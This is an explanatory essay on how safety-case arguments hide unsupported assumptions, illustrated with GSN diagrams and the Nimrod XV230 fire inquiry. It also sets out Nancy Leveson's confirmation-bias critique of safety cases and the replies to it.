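# Unsupported assumptions in safety arguments: the criticism, the proposed remedies and frontier AI

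## How a safety argument is built and where assumptions enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft, and AI companies have started to write similar documents about their models. The usual notations for diagramming these arguments include a symbol for statements that the author asks the reader to accept without evidence. Critics object that an author can use this symbol for claims on which the whole conclusion depends, and that nobody may then examine those claims.

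### Who writes a safety case, and who reads it

Safety cases began as an alternative to prescriptive rules, under which the regulator lists the precautions and the company shows that it has taken them. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the change in Britain to a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry kept its older system until the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry then recommended safety cases, and within a decade reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%. The fall reflects everything that changed offshore in those years, so it is only weak evidence that safety cases work.

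The company that builds or runs the system writes the case, or pays a consultancy to write it. The contents vary by industry, but Rushby gives a typical list: a description of the system and its environment, the arrangements for managing safety, evidence that the company has identified and controlled the risks, the laws and standards that apply, and some independent assurance that the evidence is enough. A regulator, certification authority or independent assessor then decides whether to accept the case, usually knowing less about the system than the people who wrote it.

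Early safety cases for British nuclear plants were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s British engineers were considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown, and they had no good way to fit the computers into the narrative. They decided to require an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Most of these arguments were still written as continuous prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference an industrial safety case before they could find its argument. Diagrams were meant to make the argument easier to find.

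### Two notations

The University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the more detailed of the two main diagram languages, in the 1990s. Volunteers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit company, now maintain it. The current definition is in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The core notation has six elements.

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | What may support it |
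|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Other goals, a strategy or a solution |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals bear on a higher one | Goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Nothing |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference to information, or a statement | Nothing |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author leaves unsubstantiated | Nothing |
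| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or a strategy | Nothing |

Solid arrows run downwards from each goal to whatever supports it. Hollow arrows run sideways to contexts, assumptions and justifications. An author who has not finished a branch can put a small hollow diamond under its last goal to show that support is still to come.

In Goal Structuring Notation, a context element presents "a contextual artefact", which can be a reference to a document or a statement. A justification presents "a statement of rationale", and an assumption presents "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) already used this last phrase. The guidance in the current version adds that the author asserts an assumption as true, so no further argument supports it. Under the core rules, a justification applies only to the element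 beside it, whereas an assumption applies to the entire argument below the point where the author attaches it.

The other language is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. Both draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the facts that ground it, a warrant that justifies the step from facts to claim, and backing for the warrant. In CAE, the claim stays the same, the facts become evidence, and the warrant and its backing become the argument. Rushby finds the two languages similar, except that CAE puts more weight on explaining each step and GSN puts more on the overall structure.

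*The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, 2004) describes a version of CAE that has no separate place for assumptions. In that version, evidence can be facts, assumptions, or sub-claims established by a lower argument. An assumption can therefore end a branch where a test report otherwise would, and a reader who checks only that every branch ends in evidence will accept it. GSN, by contrast, gives assumptions their own shape. The paper does suggest adding a second tree of claims about the quality of the safety case, including the quality of its evidence, and an author could defend an assumption there.

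### A two-hazard example

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a small GSN diagram. The top goal, G1, is "System is acceptably safe to operate". The strategy beneath it is to argue over all hazards, where a hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Two goals follow: G2, "Hazard 1 mitigated", and G3, "Hazard 2 mitigated". A solution supports G2 with evidence about the first hazard. G3 rests on two further claims about evidence, and the simplified diagram ends with those claims.

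Two more elements appear to the side: a context element, Con1 ("Hazard list"), and an assumption, A1 ("All hazards are completely and correctly identified").

All the evidence in the diagram concerns hazards on the list. The top goal concerns every hazard the system really has, because hazards that its owners didn't think of can still make it unsafe. The step from G2 and G3 to G1 is therefore sound only if the list includes all of the system's hazards, which is what "completely" means in A1. The word "correctly" is also necessary, because engineers may guard against the wrong thing if the list describes a hazard wrongly.

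Suppose the system has a third hazard that nobody has listed. G2 and G3 are still true, and the evidence for them may be excellent. But nobody has dealt with the third hazard, so the argument no longer gives any reason to accept G1. The system might still be safe by luck, for instance if the third hazard is trivial, but the safety case would not have shown that.

Nothing in the diagram supports A1. The diagram also shows no evidence beneath the two claims under G3, but those claims are goals, so in a finished safety case a reviewer would see the gap and ask for the missing evidence. No such gap appears under A1, because the core notation does not allow a supporting arrow to leave an assumption.

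An author can treat the completeness of the hazard list as either an assumption or a goal that needs support, since the subject matter doesn't dictate which. SCSC's standard does both. Its introduction puts "All credible hazards have been identified" in an oval, as an assumption, while its later guidance on building an argument from existing evidence puts "All relevant hazards are identified" in a rectangle, as a goal. The two statements mean nearly the same thing, so whether anyone has to produce evidence depends on which symbol the author chooses.

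Rushby reaches a similar view from logic. A claim is true only if everything it depends on is true, so there is "little difference between assumptions and other subclaims". He does see one reason to single assumptions out, which is that other statements may make no sense without them. For example, a statement about *x* divided by *y* makes no sense if *y* is zero. He would handle this by reading each subclaim as if the earlier ones were true, but every subclaim would still need support. His example has the same structure as the hazard list. An engineer argues that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, and the argument needs the premise that there are no other modes of operation. Any argument that splits a claim into cases needs a premise that the cases cover everything.

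### Unsupported, hidden and missing premises

A1 is a premise that the author states but does not support. That is a fault if the conclusion depends on A1 and the author could have obtained the evidence. The fault is at least easy to find, because a reviewer can point to the oval and ask how the author knows.

A premise is harder to find inside a context element. One of SCSC's examples of common mistakes is a goal that a system fails less than once in a million years, with a context box beside it that reads "System has no common mode failures". In a common mode failure, a single cause disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up. As an invented example, suppose that two protective channels each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.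 If instead one failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other channel, such as a shared power supply, the chance is about 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in ten thousand. The chance of both failing is a hundred times higher because the statement in the context box, which is meant for background information, is false.

SCSC's correction moves the sentence from the context box into an assumption oval. This is an improvement because a reader will now recognise the sentence as a premise, but it still has no support.

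A context element can also carry a premise without containing a sentence, as the noun phrase "Hazard list" does. Hawkins and colleagues observe that an author who cites a list in an argument implicitly asserts that it is the appropriate list for this system, in this application and environment. The reader also has to trust that its compilers were careful. Con1 therefore brings in premises of its own. Some of them overlap with A1, but deleting A1 would not remove them. Specialists also disagree about what a context element means. Rushby describes a dispute over a box labelled "Control System Definition", which one reader may take as a claim, needing evidence, that the system in service matches its definition, and another as an explanation of a term, for which no evidence is needed.

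Strategies can also contain hidden claims. SCSC warns against "load-bearing" strategies, whose text states or implies a claim that belongs in a goal. No arrow leads from such a claim to evidence, so it stays undeveloped and, in the standard's word, "unacknowledged".

Finally, an argument may depend on a premise that it never states. SCSC's guidance for reviewers gives the example of arguing that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour. The inference looks complete until someone mentions that the vehicle is on a private road. The argument needed a premise about the road, which the author may have left out because it never occurred to them.

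The standard's main worked example, a fictional and only partly developed safety case for an industrial press, comes close to the same fault. Its top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate. Its strategy is to address "all identified operating hazards", and the goals below the strategy cover three of them, each a way for the machine to trap the operator. No element states that there are no other hazards, such as a metal fragment flying out of the press. SCSC tells authors to record any significant assumption behind a strategy, but they can record only the assumptions they have noticed.

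The standard's review procedure catches some of these faults more easily than others. An early stage looks for structural errors, including claims without support, and SCSC suggests that software could do part of this work. This check will find an unsupported goal, but it would not flag an unsupported assumption or context element, because the core notation expects no support for either, and it cannot find a missing premise. Reviewers look for these problems in the later criticism stage, when they ask whether the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. SCSC says this takes extensive knowledge of the field. Outside reviewers often have less of that knowledge than the author.

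### Why notations allow assumptions

No author could support every premise. The evidence for A1 might be a report from a hazard workshop, but the report is useful only if the participants were competent and had an accurate description of the system, and each of those statements could need evidence too. Hawkins and colleagues accept that an author could often keep adding evidence forever, gaining a little more confidence each time. They think the author should stop when further effort is out of proportion to the remaining risk, judged by how likely the assertion is to be false and how much its falsity would damage the argument. By that test, A1 is a poor place to stop, because the whole conclusion fails if A1 is false.

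Some assumptions are also useful because they limit the conclusion. An analysis of failure rates may assume a certain number of operating hours per year, so operators know how far the safety case applies. They can count the hours and reopen the analysis if they exceed the figure. The notation uses the same oval for the assumption that a hazard list is complete, even though no routine measurement will reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of.

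The other argument in favour is openness. SCSC presents a GSN diagram as a way to set out the basis for a claim so that a reader can understand and challenge it, not as proof of anything. A declared assumption is much easier to challenge than one buried in prose. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists a new arrow for recording a challenge to any element and a marker for attaching a separate argument for confidence in an assumption. Hawkins and colleagues had already proposed such separate arguments as a repair for diagrams like theirs. Both the arrow and the marker are extensions to the core notation, so a diagram can be correct GSN without either.

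Stating an assumption openly helps only if somebody challenges it. Until then, the author has no duty to act and has some incentive to leave it in place. When evidence for a goal is missing, SCSC advises weakening the claim to fit the evidence and then revising every higher claim that depends on it. This is laborious and may lead to a less attractive conclusion. An author could avoid both by redrawing the goal as an assumption, which would make the diagram look finished.

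Anyone assessing a safety case, or a method for improving one, should therefore ask what happens to a premise that nobody has supported. In core GSN, it can remain in the argument, drawn as an oval, until a reviewer objects. Other methods require more. In Assurance 2.0, a later development of CAE, for example, the author must write the conditions of each step as side-claims and support those too.

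## The Nimrod safety case: an aircraft assumed safe because it had long flown

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, derived from the Comet airliner, that entered service in 1969. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for it in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the broader causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. The 2005 safety case depended on several false premises that its authors had never properly checked.

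### How the fire started

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators worked largely from photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave nevertheless had no doubt that the ignition source was a duct carrying very hot air from the engines through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank.

Three design changes had brought fuel and heat together. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines to start them. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew air from the same duct, and in about 1989 it added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

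Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. It could have escaped through a relief valve ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again through joints and seals. The next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling inside the bay. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that if the overflow explanation is right, every part of the aircraft worked as its designers intended.

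BAE Systems disputed that certainty, saying the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is a fair point about how the fuel escaped, since the RAF's Board of Inquiry had rated an overflow and a leak as equally probable. It is a weaker defence of the safety case, because the other Nimrods had the same ducts and the same bay, and anyone with access to one could compare it with what the safety case said.

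### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

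When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them remained, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk category. The two groups overlapped. For many of these hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

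The customer could have found out by reading the reports. The project team didn't read them carefully, and it had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

### The fire hazard in the dry bay

The fire risk from the cross-feed duct was listed as Hazard H73. For this hazard to kill a crew, fuel had to enter the bay, the duct had to be hot, the fuel had to touch hot metal, and the crew had to be unable to put the fire out. The safety case contained a reassuring statement about each condition. The table compares these statements with what the Military Aviation Authority reports.

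| Condition for a fatal fire | Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel enters the bay | A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| The duct is hot | The duct operates only while the engines are starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
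| Fuel touches hot metal | The ducting is insulated | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| The crew can't put the fire out | The bay has fire detection and suppression | It had neither |

The leak rate is the only one of these statements with a number, and the number is hard to believe. The RAF originally took 38 Nimrods of this type. If all 38 had flown day and night, they would have logged about 333,000 hours a year, so one leak per million hours would have meant one leak in the whole fleet every three years. The operational aircraft actually leaked about once a fortnight while flying far fewer hours. The comparison is too harsh if the rate was for a single coupling, because each aircraft had many, but the Military Aviation Authority still judges the figure far too optimistic.

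The safety case attributed the figure to experience with the fleet, stating that "from in-service data the potential for fuel pipe leakage is given as improbable". But that data contradicted the figure. The error may have arisen partly because nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks, so an engineer who looked up the leak rate would have found scattered reports and no total. Haddon-Cave blames the fleet's management for this lack of monitoring in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review.

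BAE Systems left H73 open and unclassified. The project team later classified it as "Tolerable", which meant the fleet could keep flying with the risk. According to Army Technology, a trade news site, George Baber, who had led the team, said an explosion in the dry bay was graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have called for further action. The estimate therefore affected whether anyone would look at the bay again.

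Even with a correct leak rate, the safety case would have omitted the most likely source of the fuel, an overflow during refuelling. The authors had not considered that overflowing fuel might reach the bay, even though earlier incidents had shown fuel coming out of the valve and getting back inside the fuselage. They could still have protected the aircraft by correcting the statements about the duct. That would have exposed the danger whether the fuel came from a leak or an overflow, because the duct could ignite either.

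### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these errors to an assumption by most of the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore wrote the safety case to document what they already believed.

The belief that the aircraft was safe affected where the safety case's authors looked for evidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the Review called their work "archaeological". They gathered old design data and other historical documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and did little fresh analysis to find out where it might not be. Design documents describe an aircraft as its makers intended it, so they are unlikely to show that insulation has deteriorated. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew its current condition, but the safety case's authors didn't involve them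 enough. Operators at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland, didn't know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

A long service record is evidence of safety, but it provides little information about rare accidents. Suppose a hypothetical fleet flies 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If such fires happen once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of a record that clean is only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. The chance is about 37% if they happen once in 300,000 hours, and about 74% if they happen once in a million hours. The clean record is only about twice as likely at the lowest of these rates as at the middle one, so it is weak evidence for one rate over the other.

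The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence than this. The aircraft had changed during those years, and its permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so less than half the record concerned the design that the safety case covered. The record also included warnings. The RAF had already lost three Nimrods, one of them after electrical and mechanical failures led to a punctured fuel tank and a fire that the crew couldn't suppress. Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". People who were sure that the aircraft was safe could treat each of these events as something it had survived.

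Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning a culture in which producing documents had displaced the work of making aircraft safer, and the documents did harm by reassuring people.

### Which premises a reader could have found

The safety case stated its claims about engine starting, insulation and fire suppression as facts, which was worse than declaring them as assumptions in GSN. The claims were also easy to refute. The Military Aviation Authority thinks that input from operators would have exposed the error about the duct, and someone who looked inside the bay could have seen that it had no fire-suppression equipment. The authority adds that the false statement about fire suppression may have discouraged people from thinking harder about the fire.

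The leak rate was in the data that the safety case cited, not in the safety case itself. To accept "improbable", a reader had to trust, with no support from the safety case, that the records were complete, that they covered the right couplings and that somebody had counted correctly. Tim Kelly, the University of York researcher whose thesis set out much of GSN's method, warned in 2008 about a similar shortcut. An author can claim in a diagram that all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations, and cite the hazard log as evidence. The citation looks the same whether the log is finished or 40% of the hazards are still open, as they were with the Nimrod.

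The safety case also relied on premises it did not state. One was that leaking pipes and couplings were the only important way for fuel to reach the bay. This resembles the missing premise in the industrial press example, except that the Nimrod safety case listed the hazard and left out one of its causes. Another was that the aircraft still matched its design documents.

The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway was also unstated. It led experienced people to accept weak support for all the other premises. Because the argument didn't need this belief as a step between evidence and conclusion, an author would have had no obvious place to put it in a diagram.

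### What a better diagram could have changed

Some of these faults come from the way people write arguments down, and stricter rules could have made them easier to see. If the rules had required a defence of the leak rate as a separate claim, someone would have had to produce the leak records. If they had required a list of every way fuel could enter the bay, and a defence of that list as complete, the people writing the safety case would have had a reason to look through past refuelling incidents. GSN marks an unfinished branch with a hollow diamond. If a diamond had appeared under every open hazard, a reader could have quickly seen that 40% of the hazards still needed work.

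All of this depends on the author being honest and the reader actually reading the document. By Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems concealed the open hazards, so it might well have left out the diamonds too. QinetiQ's representatives approved reports they hadn't read, and they could have approved a diagram without reading it. A stricter notation would also have done little to correct the false statement that the bay had fire suppression. An author required to support that statement could cite an old drawing, and the error would remain unless somebody inspected the aircraft.

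Haddon-Cave blames much of this carelessness on the ministry. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he describes how a 1998 defence review started years of cuts and reorganisation. The logistics branch, whose chiefs he holds particularly responsible, had to reduce its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan put more demands on the Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept them flying longer than planned. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. One former senior RAF officer recalled that airworthiness had once come first, but that by 2004 anyone who wanted promotion had to concentrate on the budget.

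In July 1998 a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness warned the ministry of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber later told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of oversight above him. Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain the failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but he doesn't excuse them.

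Lack of money for the safety case itself is a less convincing explanation. The work had nearly four years and more than £400,000, and checking whether the bay contained a fire extinguisher would have cost very little. BAE Systems still rushed it, and the project team's leaders gave it little personal attention because they were busy cutting costs.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house, make them shorter and more focused, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority did not keep the new name, and its manual calls them safety cases.

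Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, agrees that the main remedy is to change how people work, and argues that existing notations are good enough. He notes that Haddon-Cave's criticisms resemble those of Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. In Hawkins's method, the author stops after each level of the argument and looks for reasons why it might be wrong before continuing. For instance, evidence that a failure has already happened would rebut a claim that it can't happen. For the Nimrod, the fortnightly leaks would have counted as evidence against the word "improbable", provided that someone had asked the maintenance crews.

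## Leveson's objection to safety cases, and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people at the time thought that safety cases would prevent such accidents. Leveson studied them and opposed making them the basis of American regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The paper uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe.

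Leveson's central objection is that an engineer told to show that a system is safe will look for support and leave untested the assumptions that favor that conclusion. She also argues that regulators lack the staff to judge safety cases, and that some industries using them have had more accidents. Her critics answer the point about accidents well, but only partly answer the one about staff. Most of them accept that her central objection describes a real risk.

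### How the author's goal affects the evidence

Leveson's slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, give the reasoning in its shortest form:

1. An engineer can always find evidence that a system is safe and build an argument from it, whether or not the system is safe.
2. People look for evidence that confirms the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they find to fit. This is confirmation bias.
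3. The author of a safety case has the goal of proving that the system is safe.
4. The author will therefore concentrate on the evidence of safety.

Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she adds that reviewers have the same bias as authors, so a review may not correct the problem.

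The word "always" makes the opening premise very strong. Anyone can write a bad safety case for an unsafe system, but a regulator needs to know how often such a system gets a convincing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the systems submitted are safe and that 90% of those get a convincing safety case. If 60% of the unsafe systems get one too, a convincing safety case raises the chance that a system is safe only from 80% to about 86%. If only 10% of the unsafe systems get one, the chance rises to about 97%. Leveson's conclusion requires unsafe systems to get convincing safety cases at something close to the 60% rate, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

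The hazard-list diagram from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues shows how the bias would leave an assumption untested. An author who wants to conclude "System is acceptably safe to operate" needs evidence that the safeguards against each listed hazard work. Collecting that evidence can take months, and none of it shows whether the list is complete. To test whether it is, the author would have to look for a hazard that isn't on the list, and finding one would mean more work and a weaker conclusion.

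### Wrong assumptions without bias

Leveson also makes a point about assumptions that does not depend on anyone's motives. According to her slides, accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements. The software met its specification, but the specification was wrong, often because it was based on incomplete or mistaken assumptions about how the machine it controlled would operate. Testing the software against its specification won't reveal such a mistake, because the specification contains it.

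Leveson thinks that much of safety engineering relies on assumptions of this kind. One is that accidents happen because components fail, so more reliable components make a safer system. Another is that a system stays the same throughout its life. Both were more reasonable for simple electromechanical equipment than for systems that depend on software. An impartial engineer trained in the older methods could make either assumption without noticing.

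Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. In her technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw a model of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They work out what the controllers must prevent, then search for scenarios in which the controllers would fail to prevent it, including scenarios where no component breaks.

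A team used STPA to assess whether a new American missile defence system could launch by accident. The assessment was "non-advocate", meaning that the assessors were not there to defend the system. They found so many ways this could happen that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended, and the cause was a case missing from the software or obscure timing. Leveson also reports that STPA identified causes on a Japanese unmanned cargo spacecraft that fault trees, the older technique, had missed.

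These results come from the inventor of the method, and the missile assessment changed both the technique and the assessors' goal, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The results support looking for danger directly, but they are weaker evidence against safety cases, because a safety case can include STPA results. In *Measurement + Control* (2013), another post to the mailing list, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, hoped that an engineer from outside both camps would get a system certified using STPA and Goal Structuring Notation together. The aim was to show that designing a safe system and demonstrating its safety are complementary.

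### Watching assumptions with leading indicators

Leveson published her own method for handling assumptions in 2015, in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies often use general ones, such as a growing backlog of maintenance. Leveson proposes deriving them from the assumptions engineers made when analysing hazards and designing the system. The engineers record each important assumption, choose something to monitor that would show if it was failing, and decide in advance who will respond and how.

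She draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for military planning. Planners identify the assumptions that a plan depends on and that events could plausibly overturn. They then take "shaping actions" to keep an assumption true and "hedging actions" to limit the damage if it fails.

An infusion pump that gives insulin to patients at home can illustrate the steps, though the details here are invented. A patient can press a button for an extra dose, which is dangerous if the patient's blood sugar is already low. The designers assume that patients will follow the user's guide and measure their blood sugar first, so they decide not to make the pump block the dose. They record this assumption beside the hazard it controls. As a shaping action, the pump displays a reminder whenever someone presses the button. As a hedging action, the software limits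 the size of any single extra dose.

The pump's memory stores both measurements and doses, so each month the manufacturer can calculate the leading indicator, which is the share of extra doses that had no measurement in the preceding 15 minutes. The manufacturer decides to respond if this share exceeds 5%. For a year it stays near 2%. Then a large clinic starts issuing pumps without a training session, and the share rises to 9%. No patient has been harmed yet, but the assumption no longer holds well enough. The manufacturer restores the training, changes the software to require a measurement before an extra dose, and repeats its analysis of low blood sugar.

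Under this method a system can go into service with an unsupported assumption, but somebody has to keep checking it. That suits assumptions about how people use and maintain a system, which may be true at first and become false later. For example, monitoring how long the Nimrod's cross-feed duct stayed hot would soon have contradicted the statement that it operated only during engine starts. But if an assumption is false from the first day, people will be exposed to the danger before the indicator reveals it, so it is better to test such an assumption beforehand where possible.

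The method also depends on someone noticing the assumption. The assumption that "all hazards are completely and correctly identified" is easy to write down but hard to monitor. The closest thing to an indicator is a report of a near miss that matches no hazard on the list. One such report would disprove the assumption, but the assumption could still be false after many years without one, especially if the missing hazard is rare.

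### Whether other kinds of regulation avoid the bias

Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation. In a later post in the same discussion, she says that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company neither chooses what to tell the regulator nor leaves out negative evidence.

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, disagreed with Leveson. He argued that the developer supplies the evidence under any system of regulation and can be selective about it. Records may show that a review took place without showing whether the reviewers looked hard for faults. Chambers is right about work that requires judgement. A rule can require a hazard analysis, but the people who carry it out still decide when they have found enough hazards. Leveson's claim is more convincing for fixed tests with fixed pass marks, since a company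 that must run a test and report the result can't drop it for fear of failing.

Prescriptive regulation has its own assumption, that the rules are adequate for the system in question. Tracy White, another engineer on the list, complained that people from prescriptive industries write safety cases that amount to saying the system is safe because they did *x*, *y* and *z*, and never explain why those steps were enough. An aircraft or drilling rig with an unusual design could satisfy every rule and still have a hazard that the rule-makers did not foresee. A safety case at least lets the author defend the choice of precautions.

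Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, objected to the term "confirmation bias". For him, it means acting as if a belief were true, finding that the world seems to fit it, and so believing it more strongly. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that psychologists do not define it so narrowly. The disagreement over the term matters little here, because Ladkin recognised the problem she was describing. A reader with hundreds of pages of argument, many assumptions and too little expertise to follow half of it may end up accepting the conclusion almost on faith. Ladkin also cautioned that critics can nearly always find holes in such an argument, but some of the systems turn out to be safe anyway. An unsupported assumption is a reason to reject the argument, but it may be very weak evidence about the system.

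There is hardly any experimental evidence on whether safety cases make the bias worse. One contributor, who had taught logic for decades, expected assessors to be equally prone to it when reading safety cases and civil aviation certification documents. The same contributor had found only one study on whether the bias affects how people assess arguments. Rae thought that stating the reasons for believing a system is safe should help counteract the bias, because other people can then examine them. That is plausible, but a clear and well-organised argument might also make readers less suspicious.

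Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, writing that research has shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hobbs ran an experiment to test whether an author's notation influences the structure of the argument. That is useful to know, because a notation could encourage authors to put a doubtful claim in one kind of box rather than another, but structure is only indirectly related to bias. To measure bias, an experimenter could give authors a system with known faults, ask half of them to show that it is safe and the other half to show that it is unsafe, and count the faults each group reports.

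Rae proposed research of this kind in 2014. He wanted to know which errors reviewers are good and bad at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them, and whether telling them in advance that a system is probably safe changes what they find. He also suggested that people on opposite sides of the dispute design the experiments together, so that neither side could easily dismiss the results.

### Regulators and accident rates

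Even a biased author might do little harm if a capable regulator attacked the argument. Peter Wilkinson makes this reply in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" by Professor Nancy Leveson* (2011, revised 2014), his review of Leveson's paper. Wilkinson was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and the Board listed both the review and the paper in its *Working Papers on the Safety Case Regulatory Model and its Attributes* (2014). He had helped develop the offshore safety case systems in Britain and Australia, so he knew them well and had a reason to defend them.

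Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem. He says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging what companies submit, and he complains that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role.

Leveson's objection about staff applies to this safeguard. If companies can choose their own methods of argument, regulators must be able to judge any method a company might choose. Leveson doubts that many people could do this well, and includes herself among those who couldn't. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted companies' calculations of the probability of an accident. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable if they didn't understand the designs, and he had no answer. Such a calculation can contain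 dozens of assumptions about what fails and how often, and a reader who doesn't know the design can't tell which are doubtful.

She also gives figures for offshore oil. Norway had about 100 people doing compliance and audit work on 105 installations, all with a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. American installations may be simpler on average, so the comparison could exaggerate the shortage, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Wilkinson's answer works for countries that pay for a strong regulator. A weak regulator probably won't test the assumptions that the author left untested.

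Leveson's claim about accidents is weaker. Her paper says that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson points out that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. The data he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after, but Leveson still needed evidence for her claim.

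She also points to American civil aviation and to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which have excellent safety records without using safety cases. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules are much easier to write for the Navy, which runs a few classes of similar submarines, than for offshore companies, which run many kinds of installation, often with unique designs. Leveson herself calls it "dicey at best" to explain differences in accident rates between countries by how they regulate, and the same caution applies to differences between industries.

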